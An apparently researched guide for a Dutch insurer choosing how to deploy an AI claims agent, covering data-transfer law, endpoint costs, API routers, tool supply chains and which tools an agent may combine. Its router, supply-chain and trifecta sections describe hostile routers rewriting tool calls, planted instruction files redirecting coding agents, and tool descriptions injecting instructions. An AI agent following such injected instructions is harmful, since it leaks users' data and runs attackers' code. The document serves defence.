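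In June 2025, a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, to guarantee under oath that the company would never pass French citizens' data to US authorities without French approval. Carniaux could not give that guarantee, but said such a case had never arisen. Encryption with the customer's own keys offers limited protection against such disclosure. At OpenAI, it applies to stored content, but ordinary inference requires a readable prompt.

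The US also limits what its own companies may send abroad. A Justice Department rule, in force since 8 April 2025, restricts dealings that give China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba or Venezuela, or people and companies tied to them, access to Americans' sensitive data in bulk. Data counts as bulk once it covers more than 10,000 people for health or financial data, or 100,000 for many combinations of ordinary identifiers, over twelve months. The rule forbids selling such data to these recipients and allows supplier contracts with them only if the US company meets federal security requirements. Data that has been encrypted or stripped of names is still covered. A US insurer whose agent used a model service in China could cross the health threshold within a year. The rule does not directly bind a Dutch insurer handling Dutch claims.

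Chinese law combines duties to assist the state with controls on data exports. The National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to support state intelligence work. The Data Security Law forbids them to give data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. Since March 2024, a company has needed no special procedure to export the ordinary personal data of fewer than 100,000 people in a year. It needs a government security assessment if it exports the data of more than one million people, or more than 10,000 if the data is sensitive. Data that comes from abroad, is processed in China and leaves again is exempt if no Chinese personal or "important" data has been added. The export rules would therefore rarely stop a Dutch deployer from getting its results back. Sending the data to China lawfully is harder, because the EU has made no adequacy decision for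 China.

### DeepSeek's service and DeepSeek's weights

South Korea's privacy regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, examined the Chinese company DeepSeek's chatbot soon after it launched there in January 2025. DeepSeek suspended new downloads in February. On 24 April, the commission reported that the service had sent users' personal data to companies in China and the United States without obtaining consent or disclosing the transfers in its privacy policy.

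The data, which included the text of users' prompts along with device and network information, went to Volcano Engine, a cloud company affiliated with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. DeepSeek said it used Volcano to improve security and the user interface. The commission considered the transfer of prompts unnecessary, and DeepSeek had blocked it on 10 April. The commission told DeepSeek to delete the prompts it had already transferred and to establish a legal basis for sending data abroad. Downloads resumed on 28 April with a revised privacy policy.

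The missing controls were an accurate list of recipients and a legal basis for each transfer. Users who had accepted that a Chinese company would read their prompts could not learn from its policy that a second company would read them too. Recording the app's traffic would reveal the second company only if the app contacted it directly.

These findings concern DeepSeek's own service, but DeepSeek also publishes open weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, which anyone with suitable computers can run. If the insurer runs the weights on a machine in the Netherlands, its prompts go to that machine, and DeepSeek receives nothing unless the surrounding software sends it data. Google Cloud hosts several DeepSeek models, as well as Kimi, Qwen and GLM models from other Chinese developers. A customer that uses them there sends its prompts to Google, at the endpoint it has chosen.

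Moving the weights solves the problem of who receives the prompts, but the model itself may still have political bias, hidden behaviour from training, or weak resistance to prompt injection. The deployer should also avoid running unexamined code that comes with the weights, and should check the name of the provider as well as the model, because "DeepSeek" on a price list may refer to weights on a European server or to the company's own service in China.

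### The insurer's choice

The insurer can now compare a global endpoint, an EU endpoint and self-hosting. Anthropic's *Claude Model Pricing* lists Claude Opus 4.7 on Bedrock at $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens with global routing, and at $5.50 and $27.50 with routing within a region or geography.

Suppose the opening prompt for a claim has 10,000 tokens and each tool call adds 2,000. Six requests then contain 90,000 input tokens in total, by the formula given earlier. If the model also writes 3,000 tokens, a claim costs 52.5 cents at the global price and 57.75 cents at the EU price, before caching discounts. For self-hosting, suppose a Dutch hosting company rents out graphics processors (GPUs) year-round at $3 an hour each. One may be enough for a smaller open model such as OpenAI's gpt-oss 120B, while the largest open models need eight or more.

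| Option | Where the model runs | Who operates it | Yearly cost for 50,000 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global endpoint | Any commercial AWS region | Amazon | $26,250 |
| EU endpoint | AWS regions in the EU | Amazon | $28,875 |
| Smaller open model, one GPU | The Netherlands | The insurer | $26,280, plus staff and back-up |
| Large open model, eight GPUs | The Netherlands | The insurer | $210,240, plus staff and back-up |

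The EU endpoint keeps inference in Europe for $2,625 a year, so the insurer has little reason to choose the global one. But a US company still operates the model, which leaves the insurer exposed to US law. Self-hosting removes the outside inference provider, but the insurer must then secure and update the system itself, and test whether the smaller model handles claims well enough and resists malicious e-mails. Renting the GPUs from a US cloud company instead of a Dutch one would bring back much of the exposure to US law.

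Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied to most insurers since January 2025, a contract for such a service must state the regions or countries where the supplier processes and stores data, and require the supplier to give notice before changing them. Standard terms may not meet these requirements. Microsoft, for instance, listed nine countries in Azure's EU data zone in May 2026 and reserves the right to add others without notice. A customer using that zone would need to agree on the whole zone as the permitted region or negotiate advance notice of each new country.

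For small household claims, the sensible choice is the EU endpoint, with a model outside Anthropic's 30-day rule and an account policy that refuses global routing. The insurer should also avoid routers that could redirect requests to another provider. Web search needs a separate decision because it currently runs on Anthropic's servers, and moving the model to Amazon does not by itself move the search into the EU. For injury claims, self-hosting could be the better choice, because those e-mails contain medical records and a foreign disclosure order would do more harm.

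## Deciding whether to put a router between agent and model

The insurer's claims agent can send its requests straight to Amazon's EU endpoint or through a router. A router receives everything the inference provider receives, so if the insurer uses one, its inventory has to list a second destination for e-mails, photographs and customer records.

### Why deployers use routers

Companies with many agents use a gateway mainly to manage them in one place. According to Anthropic, the gateway can hold the provider's key, so each developer needs only a gateway key, which the company can revoke without affecting the others. It can also record each team's usage, enforce budgets, log every request, and switch providers without changes on developers' machines. Many routers can also send a request to another provider when the first is unavailable (failover). According to *What the Middleman Delivers*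 (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), some users choose routers for lower prices, convenient payment, or access to models that providers don't offer in their region.

Most agents are easy to connect to a router. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a large commercial router. A custom endpoint made sense for 25 of them, and 23 of those let users supply their own key or endpoint.

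### Where the encryption ends

*The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a router handles a request. The agent sends the request with a key that the router issued. The router checks this key, chooses one of its own accounts with a provider, attaches that account's key and forwards the request. It then passes the answer back and counts the tokens for billing.

The router has to read the request and replace the API key, so the agent's encrypted connection ends at the router, which opens a second one to the provider. Encryption protects both connections from outsiders, but inside the router the prompts, tool calls and tool results are in plain text, along with any passwords they contain. The router can read them without breaking the encryption because the user chose it as the endpoint.

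The router can also change what it forwards, including tool calls, and the agent's software can't check that a tool call came from the model. Luo and colleagues argue that this gap exists even when the router is honest, since users who let a router read their traffic have not agreed to let it decide what their agent does. Safety training can't prevent such changes, because the router makes them after the model has answered.

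Routers can also form chains. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) gives an example in which a reseller buys from a wholesaler, the wholesaler uses OpenRouter, and OpenRouter forwards the request to the company running the model. All four can read the request, but the user has configured only the reseller and cannot see the others.

### Hostile routers on the resale market

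*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, 2026) tested what router operators do with this access. The researchers bought access to 28 paid routers through the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and through Shopify-hosted shops, and collected 400 free ones from public communities. Crosley, who worked through the full paper, explains the method. The researchers opened an account with each router and connected a sandboxed coding agent, which worked on programming tasks and carried out every tool call it received. As it worked, they watched for unexpected connections, file changes and processes. The agent's traffic included planted keys to Amazon cloud accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet. The researchers counted a router as altering responses only if it substituted a command or software package that an attacker controlled.

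| Behaviour | Paid routers (28) | Free routers (400) |
|---|---|---|
| Altered tool calls | 1 | 8 |
| Used a planted Amazon key | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

The wallet held less than $50. Two of the free routers that altered tool calls also concealed that they were doing so. One altered nothing during the first 50 requests, and the other altered calls only in certain programming projects where the agent ran without asking for approval. A short trial could have missed both.

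None of the 28 paid routers was caught misusing a planted key, but the sample is too small to show that paid routers are safer than free ones. If they misused keys as often as the free ones did, a sample of 28 would still contain no case about 30 percent of the time. The test also can't detect a router that only copies data, because copying leaves the response unchanged and a planted key reveals theft only if someone uses it.

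Two further experiments showed that an honest router can also expose its users. In the first, Liu and colleagues leaked one of their own OpenAI keys in forums and chat groups that router operators use. Other people used it to generate 100 million tokens, and the traffic exposed more than seven Codex sessions.

In the second, the researchers set up decoy routers with weak passwords or known flaws. The decoys drew more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts and then became links in working router chains. They processed about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. In 401 of those sessions, the agent was already running tool calls without asking for approval. A user who had configured only the first router in a chain could not see the decoy.

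Wu and colleagues tested a different part of the market, choosing 20 routers that had English interfaces and accepted cards or PayPal. They found no malicious additions in 3,332 answers to coding and set-up questions. However, each request stood alone and none ran a tool, so a router that attacks only valuable targets might not have acted.

In the same tests, four routers returned tool calls that the request had expressly forbidden, although none did so in a second round. On questions chosen to distinguish the advertised model from cheaper ones, seven of the ten low-priced routers differed in accuracy from the official service, compared with two of the ten that charged the official price or more. The difference between price groups could be due to chance (p = 0.07), and either added instructions or a substituted model could explain a mismatch in accuracy.

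Five routers reported 4,200 to 60,000 more input tokens than the official service for identical requests. Wu and colleagues could check the bill at only one of the five, and it charged for the extra tokens. Most of that router's extra tokens were cached, however, and cached tokens usually cost less. An extra 4,200 tokens in each of the insurer's six requests would increase the input for a claim by 28 percent.

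### What an altered response does to an agent

In *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (July 2026), Fu, Li and colleagues measured what happens when an agent is connected to a hostile router. They wrote 400 harmful tool calls that ran malicious code, introduced bugs, stole data or tampered with software dependencies. They then had Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and OpenCode work on three real programming tasks. They replayed recorded model responses and inserted one harmful call per run, so that the router's change was the only difference from an ordinary run. Each configuration had 1,200 runs.

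None of the four agents blocked any harmful calls, whether the router crudely replaced the response or adjusted the surrounding explanation to match. This held across ten permission settings, including some that should have been stricter. Claude Code's planning mode, for example, is meant to be read-only, but it enforced this through the prompt, which has no effect on a call the model did not write. Where an agent had an automatic reviewer, its review requests passed through the same router.

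These results apply to agents that act without a person's approval. Fu and colleagues left out Claude Code's default mode, which repeatedly asks the user to approve actions. They measured whether agents stopped the calls, not how much damage each call caused.

A user might not notice the change by looking at the finished work. In a separate comparison of four models, success on the programming tasks fell by only 0.9 to 7.3 percentage points. Luo and colleagues had a test router weaken the security of bug fixes for Django, a framework for building websites. In 69 percent of cases, the code passed its public tests but failed a hidden security check.

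### Defences on the deployer's side

Both groups tested defences that a deployer can add without the provider's help. One is an allowlist, which permits only listed websites and software packages. Another scores each tool call by how unusual it looks, and a third uses a second model to review each call.

| Defence | Study | Harmful calls caught | Harmless calls caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allowlist | Liu and colleagues, as reported by Crosley | 100%, but none once the attacker planned for it | 1.0% of harmless calls |
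| Allowlist | Fu and colleagues | 31–44% | 30–44% of all blocked calls were harmless |
| Anomaly score | Liu and colleagues, as reported by Crosley | 89% of plain attacks, about half of disguised ones | 6.7% of harmless calls |
| Review by a second model | Fu and colleagues | 39–64%, depending on the model and attack | 9–53% of all blocked calls were harmless |

The two allowlist results differ because the attacks were different. In Liu and colleagues' main test, every attack used a website or package that was not on the allowlist. When the attacker used a permitted website or a script already on the machine, the allowlist stopped none of the attacks. Almost a third of Fu and colleagues' harmful calls wrote or edited files, which may not involve a website or package to check.

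The second-model reviewers connected directly to their providers because a hostile router could otherwise have altered their verdicts. A deployer with such a connection could often use it for the agent too.

Liu and colleagues also tested a log of every request and response. It blocks nothing, but deployers can use it after an incident to identify which sessions passed through a suspect router.

The insurer's agent makes only a few kinds of tool call, so ordinary code can check them more tightly than it can check a coding agent's commands. A rule that replies may go only to the claimant's address still works even if a router has rewritten the call. But it would not catch a router changing the payment offer in the reply's text, and nothing on the insurer's side can stop a router from keeping a copy of the customer's record.

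Liu and colleagues want providers to sign tool calls so that the agent can detect changes. Luo and colleagues want the same, and built such a system on a widely used open-source router. Their system rejected every altered response, raised no false alarms and added almost no delay. Crosley reports that, in April 2026, Liu and colleagues knew of no major provider that offered signed tool calls. A signature alone would not stop the router from reading the traffic, so Xie and colleagues propose a router that uses attestation to prove which software handles the traffic.

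### Who may change the endpoint

A deployer that decides against a router may still end up with one if someone else can change the agent's endpoint setting. Claude Code once had a flaw, CVE-2026-21852, that let a downloaded project redirect the program's requests to an attacker's server, which could capture the user's key.

Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* (October 2026) describes a related attack. The company's software stopped a customer's coding agent from installing a known malicious package. The agent was following an instruction file in the Downloads folder, the kind that coding agents read at the start of a session and then follow. Nobody knew how the file got there, but Forever Security found that a website could place one in that folder without the user clicking anything.

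The planted file made the agent rewrite its own configuration, after which the agent could install malware or hand over its login token. Forever Security reproduced the attack on Codex and Claude Code. An agent's configuration can also contain the address where it sends model requests, so an agent that can rewrite its configuration could send all its later prompts through an attacker's router.

In the customer's case, the block on the package stopped the attack late. Starting the agent in a folder that websites cannot write to would have kept it from reading the file. Forever Security says that about half its customers run a coding agent in the Downloads folder. KIberblick's *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* (2026) notes that Forever Security sells monitoring for agents and that nobody has independently checked its figures.

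A deployer can lock the endpoint even if, as Forever Security argues, OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch because agents are supposed to follow the instructions in such files. Anthropic lets administrators set Claude Code's gateway address in a managed settings file that developers cannot override. In version 2.1.285 and later, another setting makes Claude Code refuse any other destination, including Anthropic itself.

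The lock works only if the agent doesn't have permission to edit the managed file. It doesn't cover Anthropic's desktop app, which takes its gateway address from a separate configuration that needs its own lock. Users can check Claude Code's status screen, which Anthropic says shows an address line only if someone has set a gateway.

### Direct connection, own gateway or commercial router

| Connection | Who can read and alter the traffic | Main benefit | Main weakness |
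|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The inference provider | Fewest recipients | The deployer manages keys, budgets and logs for each agent |
| Self-run gateway | The deployer and the inference provider | Central keys, limits and logs | One flaw can expose every key and prompt |
| Commercial router with a known operator | The router company and the providers it uses | Many models, failover, one bill | Another company to vet |
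| Reseller or free router | The operator and possibly further routers | Low price, access in restricted regions | Documented theft and tampering |

Liu and colleagues' results apply to the last row. Most of their routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and two open-source templates accounted for most of the free ones. They did not test OpenRouter or LiteLLM, a popular open-source gateway that companies can run themselves, though they discuss both. Wu and colleagues did not name the 20 services they tested. Neither study therefore gives a rate of tampering for well-known commercial routers, so a company considering one has to rely mainly on the contract and what it can learn about the operator. The company should ask where the router runs, whether it keeps prompts, which providers it uses, and whether customers can restrict requests to a chosen provider and region.

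A self-run gateway avoids the extra recipient, but the deployer has to secure it. Crosley describes eleven security advisories for LiteLLM that a public database added on 1 October 2026. One flaw let anyone with a gateway key make LiteLLM send its provider keys to a server they chose. Fixes had been available since August, and none of the eleven advisories covers releases from 1.97.0 onward. Attackers had also published malicious versions of the LiteLLM package in March.

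*InferD* (2026) describes a decoy LiteLLM gateway. Attackers sent it programs designed to collect passwords and cloud keys and return them in the gateway's own response, so a monitor looking for unusual outgoing connections would have missed the theft. A gateway that holds real keys should therefore accept connections only from the deployer's own systems, and its prompt log needs the same protection as the customer database.

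The insurer has one agent and one model, so a direct connection to Amazon is enough. Even a reseller charging half the EU price would save it only about $14,400 a year on 50,000 claims, and the reseller could read every claim. If the insurer later runs more agents, its own gateway could manage their keys and logs without adding an outside recipient. Someone would have to keep the gateway patched. Its failover list should contain only EU endpoints, or an outage could send customers' records outside the EU.

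## Vetting tools, plugins and packages before installing them

Connecting directly to Amazon keeps routers from reading the insurer's prompts, but the agent also runs code from other suppliers. This includes the tool that sends replies, the Python packages its scripts need, and any plugin that staff add. All of it works with the agent's access to mail and customer records. The insurer should therefore have an admission procedure, and should let nobody, including the agent, install anything outside it:

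1. Identify the publisher. If a tool uses a company's service, start from that company's own website and follow its link to the code.
2. Read the code and the tool descriptions, which the model uses to decide when and how to call each tool.
3. Lock (or "pin") the exact version of the tool and of every package it depends on. The lock should include a hash, a fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file.
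4. Check the signature or publishing record, if there is one, to see which build process produced the file.
5. Run the tool on fictitious data and compare what it sent with what it should have sent.
6. Repeat these steps for every update, concentrating on what changed.

### postmark-mcp

Postmark, a company that delivers e-mail for other businesses, offers an MCP server on GitHub that lets agents send e-mail. In September 2025, a developer with no connection to Postmark copied the code and published it as "postmark-mcp" on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. According to Koi, the security company that discovered the attack, earlier versions worked normally. Version 1.0.16 added one line that sent a blind copy of every e-mail to an address the developer controlled.

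Koi warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious, but this one had almost no history. The Hacker News reports that the developer uploaded the package on 15 September and released the malicious version two days later, and that the package was downloaded 1,643 times in total. Koi estimates that about 300 organisations were sending the developer 3,000 to 15,000 e-mails a day, but acknowledges that this is guesswork, which assumes 1,500 downloads a week with a fifth of them in active use.

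The developer deleted the package from npm after Koi made contact. Copies already on users' machines kept working, so users had to uninstall the tool themselves and replace any passwords they had sent through it.

Checking who had published the npm package would have been enough to avoid this attack, because Postmark never published it. Looking up the developer would not have helped, since he used his real name and had a history of legitimate projects. Anyone who had locked an earlier version was safe until the next update, and comparing the two versions would have shown the new line of code. A test with made-up data would also have revealed the copies, but only if the tester checked the recipients in the mail service's log, because the agent received only confirmation that the message had been sent. Restricting the tool's network access would not have stopped the copies, because they went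 out through Postmark's own service, like the genuine e-mails.

### What registries check

Registries that specialise in MCP servers do little to confirm who publishes a tool. For *Toward Understanding Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol Ecosystem*, Li and Gao (2025) collected 67,057 servers from six registries in June and July 2025 and found no meaningful vetting of submissions. Four of the registries only list links, nearly all of them to GitHub. When a developer deletes or renames a GitHub account, someone else may be able to claim the old name and put different code at the old address. Li and Gao found 212 listings that pointed to deleted accounts anyone could claim and 304 that pointed to the former names of renamed accounts, together about 1 percent of the links. They did not count actual takeovers.

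A genuine publisher can also lose control of its code. The registry mcp.so displays configuration examples that developers submit, and some developers had left their own credentials in them. Li and Gao found nine GitHub tokens in these examples, and five still worked.

Package names can also confuse users. On npm, the study found 408 groups of packages whose names differed only in an addition such as "-mcp" or "-mcp-server". In 80.6 percent of these groups, the packages came from different developers. Most of these packages may be harmless, but a user cannot tell from the name which one belongs to the company whose service it uses.

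In The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026), a researcher at OX Security, which sells software security products, describes the company's study of where remote servers run. The study covered 15,465 listings from five registries, which contained 5,095 different hostnames. About 2.3 percent of the hostnames no longer led anywhere. Six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year, and the new domain owner would start receiving requests from any agent still configured to use them. Another 0.45 percent went through services that make a personal computer reachable from the internet.

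OX also counts the 15.6 percent of hostnames outside the United States as a risk. For a Dutch insurer, the servers inside the United States are the larger concern, because sending them customer data requires a legal basis for the transfer.

### LiteLLM and the Trivy scanner

Identifying the publisher does not help when attackers add malware to a genuine project, as happened to LiteLLM, the open-source gateway, on 24 March 2026. The attack began in Trivy, a free tool from Aqua Security that scans software for known vulnerabilities. In late February, an intruder stole an access token from Trivy's build system. Aqua disclosed the breach on 1 March, but replacing its credentials took several days. Aqua explains in Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks* that the attacker could have used a still-valid token to steal the new credentials.

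Trend Micro's *Your AI Gateway Was a Backdoor* reports that a criminal group called TeamPCP then changed 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's GitHub add-on to point to malicious code on 19 March. Projects that had locked the add-on to a label instead of a hash received the malicious version. The real scan still ran after the malicious code and produced normal results.

Attackers stole LiteLLM's publishing credentials and uploaded two malicious versions directly to PyPI, the main registry for Python packages. One cause was that LiteLLM's build system used Trivy without locking its version. Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*, also cite the single environment shared by all the build steps and the long-lived publishing credentials it contained. The code on GitHub stayed clean, so reading it would not have revealed the problem.

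The malware collected database passwords and keys for cloud services and model providers, and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's. The second version ran whenever Python started, even if the program didn't use LiteLLM. A researcher at FutureSearch discovered it by accident while testing a plugin for the code editor Cursor. The plugin had installed LiteLLM indirectly, and a bug in the malware overloaded the machine.

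Reports differ on how long the malicious versions were available. Willison (2026) gives FutureSearch's total for downloads over 46 minutes. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) measures the time from upload to quarantine, when the registry stopped offering the files. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) also gives a longer period in which users may have installed the malicious versions.

| Source | Time available | Downloads |
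|---|---|---|
| Dholakia and Jaff | About 40 minutes | Not given |
| FutureSearch | 46 minutes | 46,996 |
| PyPI | 2 hours 32 minutes | More than 119,000 |
| Trend Micro | About 3 hours | Not given |
| LiteLLM's advice to users | 10:39 to 16:00 UTC | Not given |

PyPI's figure deserves the most weight because PyPI received the reports, imposed the quarantine, and published its timeline a week after the first accounts. The two download counts are compatible, at about 1,020 a minute over FutureSearch's shorter period and 780 a minute over PyPI's longer one. Trend Micro's three hours looks like PyPI's figure rounded, and 16:00 is the time by which LiteLLM and PyPI had deleted the files. A deployer searching its own logs should use the longest period, since checking a few extra hours takes little effort.

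PyPI estimates that 40 to 50 percent of LiteLLM installations had no version lock and fetched the latest release. Users of LiteLLM's official container image, a ready-made package of the program and everything it needs, were not affected because the image locked its dependencies. Indirect dependencies need locks too, because FutureSearch found that 88 percent of the 2,337 packages that depend on LiteLLM would have accepted the malicious versions.

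PyPI also recommends a waiting period, during which the installer refuses any release younger than, say, three days. This gives others time to find malware, but it can delay an urgent security fix. Some update tools therefore skip the wait for security fixes by default.

### What a signature proves

After the March attack, LiteLLM began signing its container images and adopted PyPI's Trusted Publishers system. The system replaces long-lived upload credentials with short-lived ones and records which build process published each release. Users can check that record to spot a release that bypassed the normal process, as the March versions did.

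On 21 October 2026, attackers took over LiteLLM's normal release process instead, and its pipeline, in the company's words, "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0. *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to a configuration file that LiteLLM had accidentally published in May. The file contained the master key to an internal system for running coding agents. LiteLLM removed the file and noted that the key needed revoking, but did not revoke it.

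On 10 October, an attacker used the key to enter the system and took a GitHub token that belonged to the owner of LiteLLM's account. The token gave access to every repository. The attacker used it to steal two engineers' tokens, disable the protections on the release repository, and point the release process at malicious code.

A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office. That week, the company had relaxed the rule to speed up bug fixes, so any engineer could start a release and any other could approve it. The attacker used a different stolen identity for each step. Jensen and Wang note that anyone with the owner's token could have removed the rule anyway.

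The malicious version reached PyPI at about 11:40 UTC, and downloads stopped by 13:23. The container images stayed up for almost another hour because LiteLLM had to wake the staff who could remove them. The security company Wiz estimated that there were about 49,000 downloads (Martin, 2026, *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*). Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they could use. Five days after the attack, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

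A signature check would have passed in October, because the expected process had produced the file. Locking an earlier release or waiting three days before installing a new one would have avoided the malware in both attacks. In November, LiteLLM switched to a signing method that leaves no stored key for attackers to steal, but a hijacked release process could still produce valid signatures.

### Skills, plugins and a lock that failed

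Skills need the same scrutiny as packages, even if they contain only written instructions. *Plugin4Shell*, a paper by the security company AIR dated 17 September 2026, describes two pieces of the company's earlier research. AIR built a malicious skill that spread widely enough to give it control of more than 26,000 agents. It also reported that takeovers of skills' code repositories had hijacked 925 skills already in use, affecting 134,000 agents. These are AIR's own figures, and the company sells a vetted marketplace for such add-ons.

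The usual protection against such takeovers is to review one commit (a saved state of the code identified by a hash) and install only that commit. AIR found that this failed in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI because the agents requested the approved commit but did not check that they had received it. Anyone who controlled a plugin's repository could make the agent install different code without the user clicking anything, while the plugin still appeared to be fixed to the approved commit.

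According to AIR, a marketplace cannot fully correct this because the missing check belongs in the agent, so users have to update the agent. The insurer can also copy the reviewed files into a repository it controls and install plugins only from there. Someone who takes over the original repository then cannot change what the insurer installs.

### Remote tools and changed descriptions

The insurer cannot copy or lock a remote tool, so the operator can change the program after the insurer approves it. The published code is weak evidence of what the tool does because, as OX points out, the server may run different code. Anthropic says it keeps reviewing the connectors in its own directory. It advises treating any other remote tool as untrusted and testing it first on fake data, though a test shows only how the tool behaves at that time.

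Tool descriptions can also change. An agent's software fetches them again when it restarts, and Li and Gao found that it doesn't validate them. A new description can affect other tools. In one of their tests, a malicious tool's description led the model to replace the recipient of an e-mail that a legitimate tool then sent. The attack worked in nearly every run on three of the four applications tested. The tests used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and newer models may be less vulnerable.

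The insurer can save each tool's approved description and use ordinary code to compare it with the current one each time the agent starts, and block the agent from running if they differ. This check covers only descriptions, and Li and Gao were even more successful with false error messages, which a tool returns only when the agent calls it. Reviewers therefore also need to read the code that produces a tool's results.

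Reviewing a connector's code does not check the content it later fetches. Anthropic gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes malware checks and then loads a project's README containing hostile instructions. No check at installation could have found those instructions, so the deployer has to limit what the agent can do after reading such a file.

### The dispute over starting local servers

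The agent's software starts a local MCP server by reading a command from a configuration file and running it on the user's machine. OX calls this a design flaw, while Anthropic calls it expected behaviour.

In Anthropic's favour, the software has to run some command to start a local program, and a person who can edit the configuration can usually run programs on that machine already. But the person who writes the configuration may not be the machine's owner, which supports OX's view. A product might accept the entry through a web form or read it from a downloaded project, and then run an outsider's text as a command. OX says developers have downloaded the affected MCP code more than 150 million times, so a restriction in that code could protect many products whose developers had overlooked the problem.

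Claude Code has had similar flaws. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, Anthropic received three reports of code that ran before the user had consented. In one case, a downloaded project's settings could run an attacker's command before Claude Code asked whether the user trusted the folder. Anthropic kept the settings feature but made Claude Code wait for the user's consent before processing a project's settings.

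Whichever side is right, the insurer should treat the configuration as code and let only administrators change it. Each entry should start a copy of the server that the insurer has already installed and locked. Li and Gao note that npx, a common command for starting local servers, automatically fetches the latest version from npm, which would bypass the review.

### What scanners catch and miss

Scanners are good at detecting when a package starts doing something new. Koi's software flagged postmark-mcp when version 1.0.16 changed its behaviour. PyPI automatically quarantined telnyx, another package in the March campaign, after trusted researchers reported it, but the malicious version had already been available for 3 hours 42 minutes.

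Measured error rates are harder to find. In its account, Koi doesn't report how many malicious packages its software misses or how many harmless ones it flags. Among 44,499 tools, Li and Gao found 16 malicious descriptions, most of which appeared to be demonstrations. They searched mainly for one kind of marker that attackers often use, and their result doesn't show how many malicious descriptions they missed. When they used a scanner to look for leaked credentials, they had to check every hit by hand because the scanner could mistake placeholder text for a real key.

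A scanner also needs wide access to the systems it examines, which made Trivy valuable to the attackers. The insurer should lock its scanner's version by hash and run it where it cannot reach customer data or the credentials for publishing software. Even if the scan finds nothing, the insurer should still run the trial on fictitious data.

### What the insurer admits

The insurer can avoid some of this work by installing less. Its mail and database tools each have to do only one narrow job, so it can write them itself.

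| Component | Source | What the insurer locks | What it checks with fictitious claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail and database tools | Its own developers | Its code and the packages the code uses | Recipients in the mail log, queries in the database log |
| Python library for scripts | PyPI, at least three days after release | Version and hash, including indirect dependencies | Outgoing connections |
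| Claims plugin | Reviewed copy in its own repository | The copied files | Changes in which tools the agent calls |
| Web search | The search provider's servers | Nothing | Search queries in the recorded responses |

Someone other than the person requesting an update should approve it. For an urgent security fix, the insurer can skip the three-day wait, but it should still compare the new version with the old one and rerun the fictitious claims.

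## Deciding which tools may be combined

Vetting can expose a malicious tool, but legitimate tools can also leak data when combined, as the insurer's claims mailbox and reply tool could. The insurer therefore has to decide which tools one agent may have at the same time.

### The lethal trifecta

A widely used test comes from the programmer Simon Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection". Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that are dangerous in combination:

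1. access to private data
2. exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or image an attacker could control
3. a way to communicate with the outside that could carry data out

An attacker can trick an agent into stealing private data if the agent can read that data, read text from strangers and send data out. Removing any one of these capabilities stops this kind of theft. A single tool may supply more than one. For example, a mailbox contains private data and accepts text from strangers. The ability to send data out is the broadest of the three, because any tool that can request a web page, load an image or show the user a link can send data in the web address.

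Willison considers the ability to send data out the easiest of the three to remove, since private data and outside content are often what make an agent useful. In 2025, researchers showed that a hostile support ticket could make the coding tool Cursor's agent leak a developer's secret. Cursor instead advised users to choose MCP servers that read only trusted content. Willison objected that attackers have too many ways to get text in front of a model. The insurer couldn't follow Cursor's advice because its agent's job is to read strangers' e-mails.

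The test covers only data theft. Willison (2025) acknowledges in *New prompt injection papers* that an injected instruction can do other damage through an agent's tools, such as deleting files or making payments.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the test to cover such damage. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of these properties within a session:

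- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change things or communicate externally.

A session here means one run of the agent that starts with an empty context. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent needs supervision by a person or through some other reliable check. Meta gives an example of each permitted pair.

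| Pair | Example | What the deployer restricts |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | Travel assistant that searches the web and knows the customer's details | A person confirms bookings and payments; the agent opens only addresses from trusted sources |
| A and C | Research assistant that browses freely | The browser runs in isolation, without the user's logins |
| B and C | Coding agent on a company's internal systems | The agent reads only material from approved authors |

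An agent may also switch from one pair of capabilities to another during a session. For example, it could browse the web first, then permanently lose the ability to communicate before it gains access to internal systems.

Meta originally labelled every pair in its diagram "safe", but changed the label to "lower risk" after Willison objected that an agent with A and C can still do harm without access to anything private. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B includes any system that matters, so an agent without B can change things only in places such as a sandbox. This answers the objection, but the deployer still has to decide which systems matter. The insurer's payment system belongs under B even if it contains no secrets.

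The limit to one session is a weakness because an injection can outlast it. Anthropic warns that hostile text saved in an agent's memory or working files returns each time the agent starts. An agent could read a malicious e-mail in one session, save a note about it, and follow the note in a later session that has database access. The insurer should therefore also treat anything the agent saves after reading outside text as untrusted.

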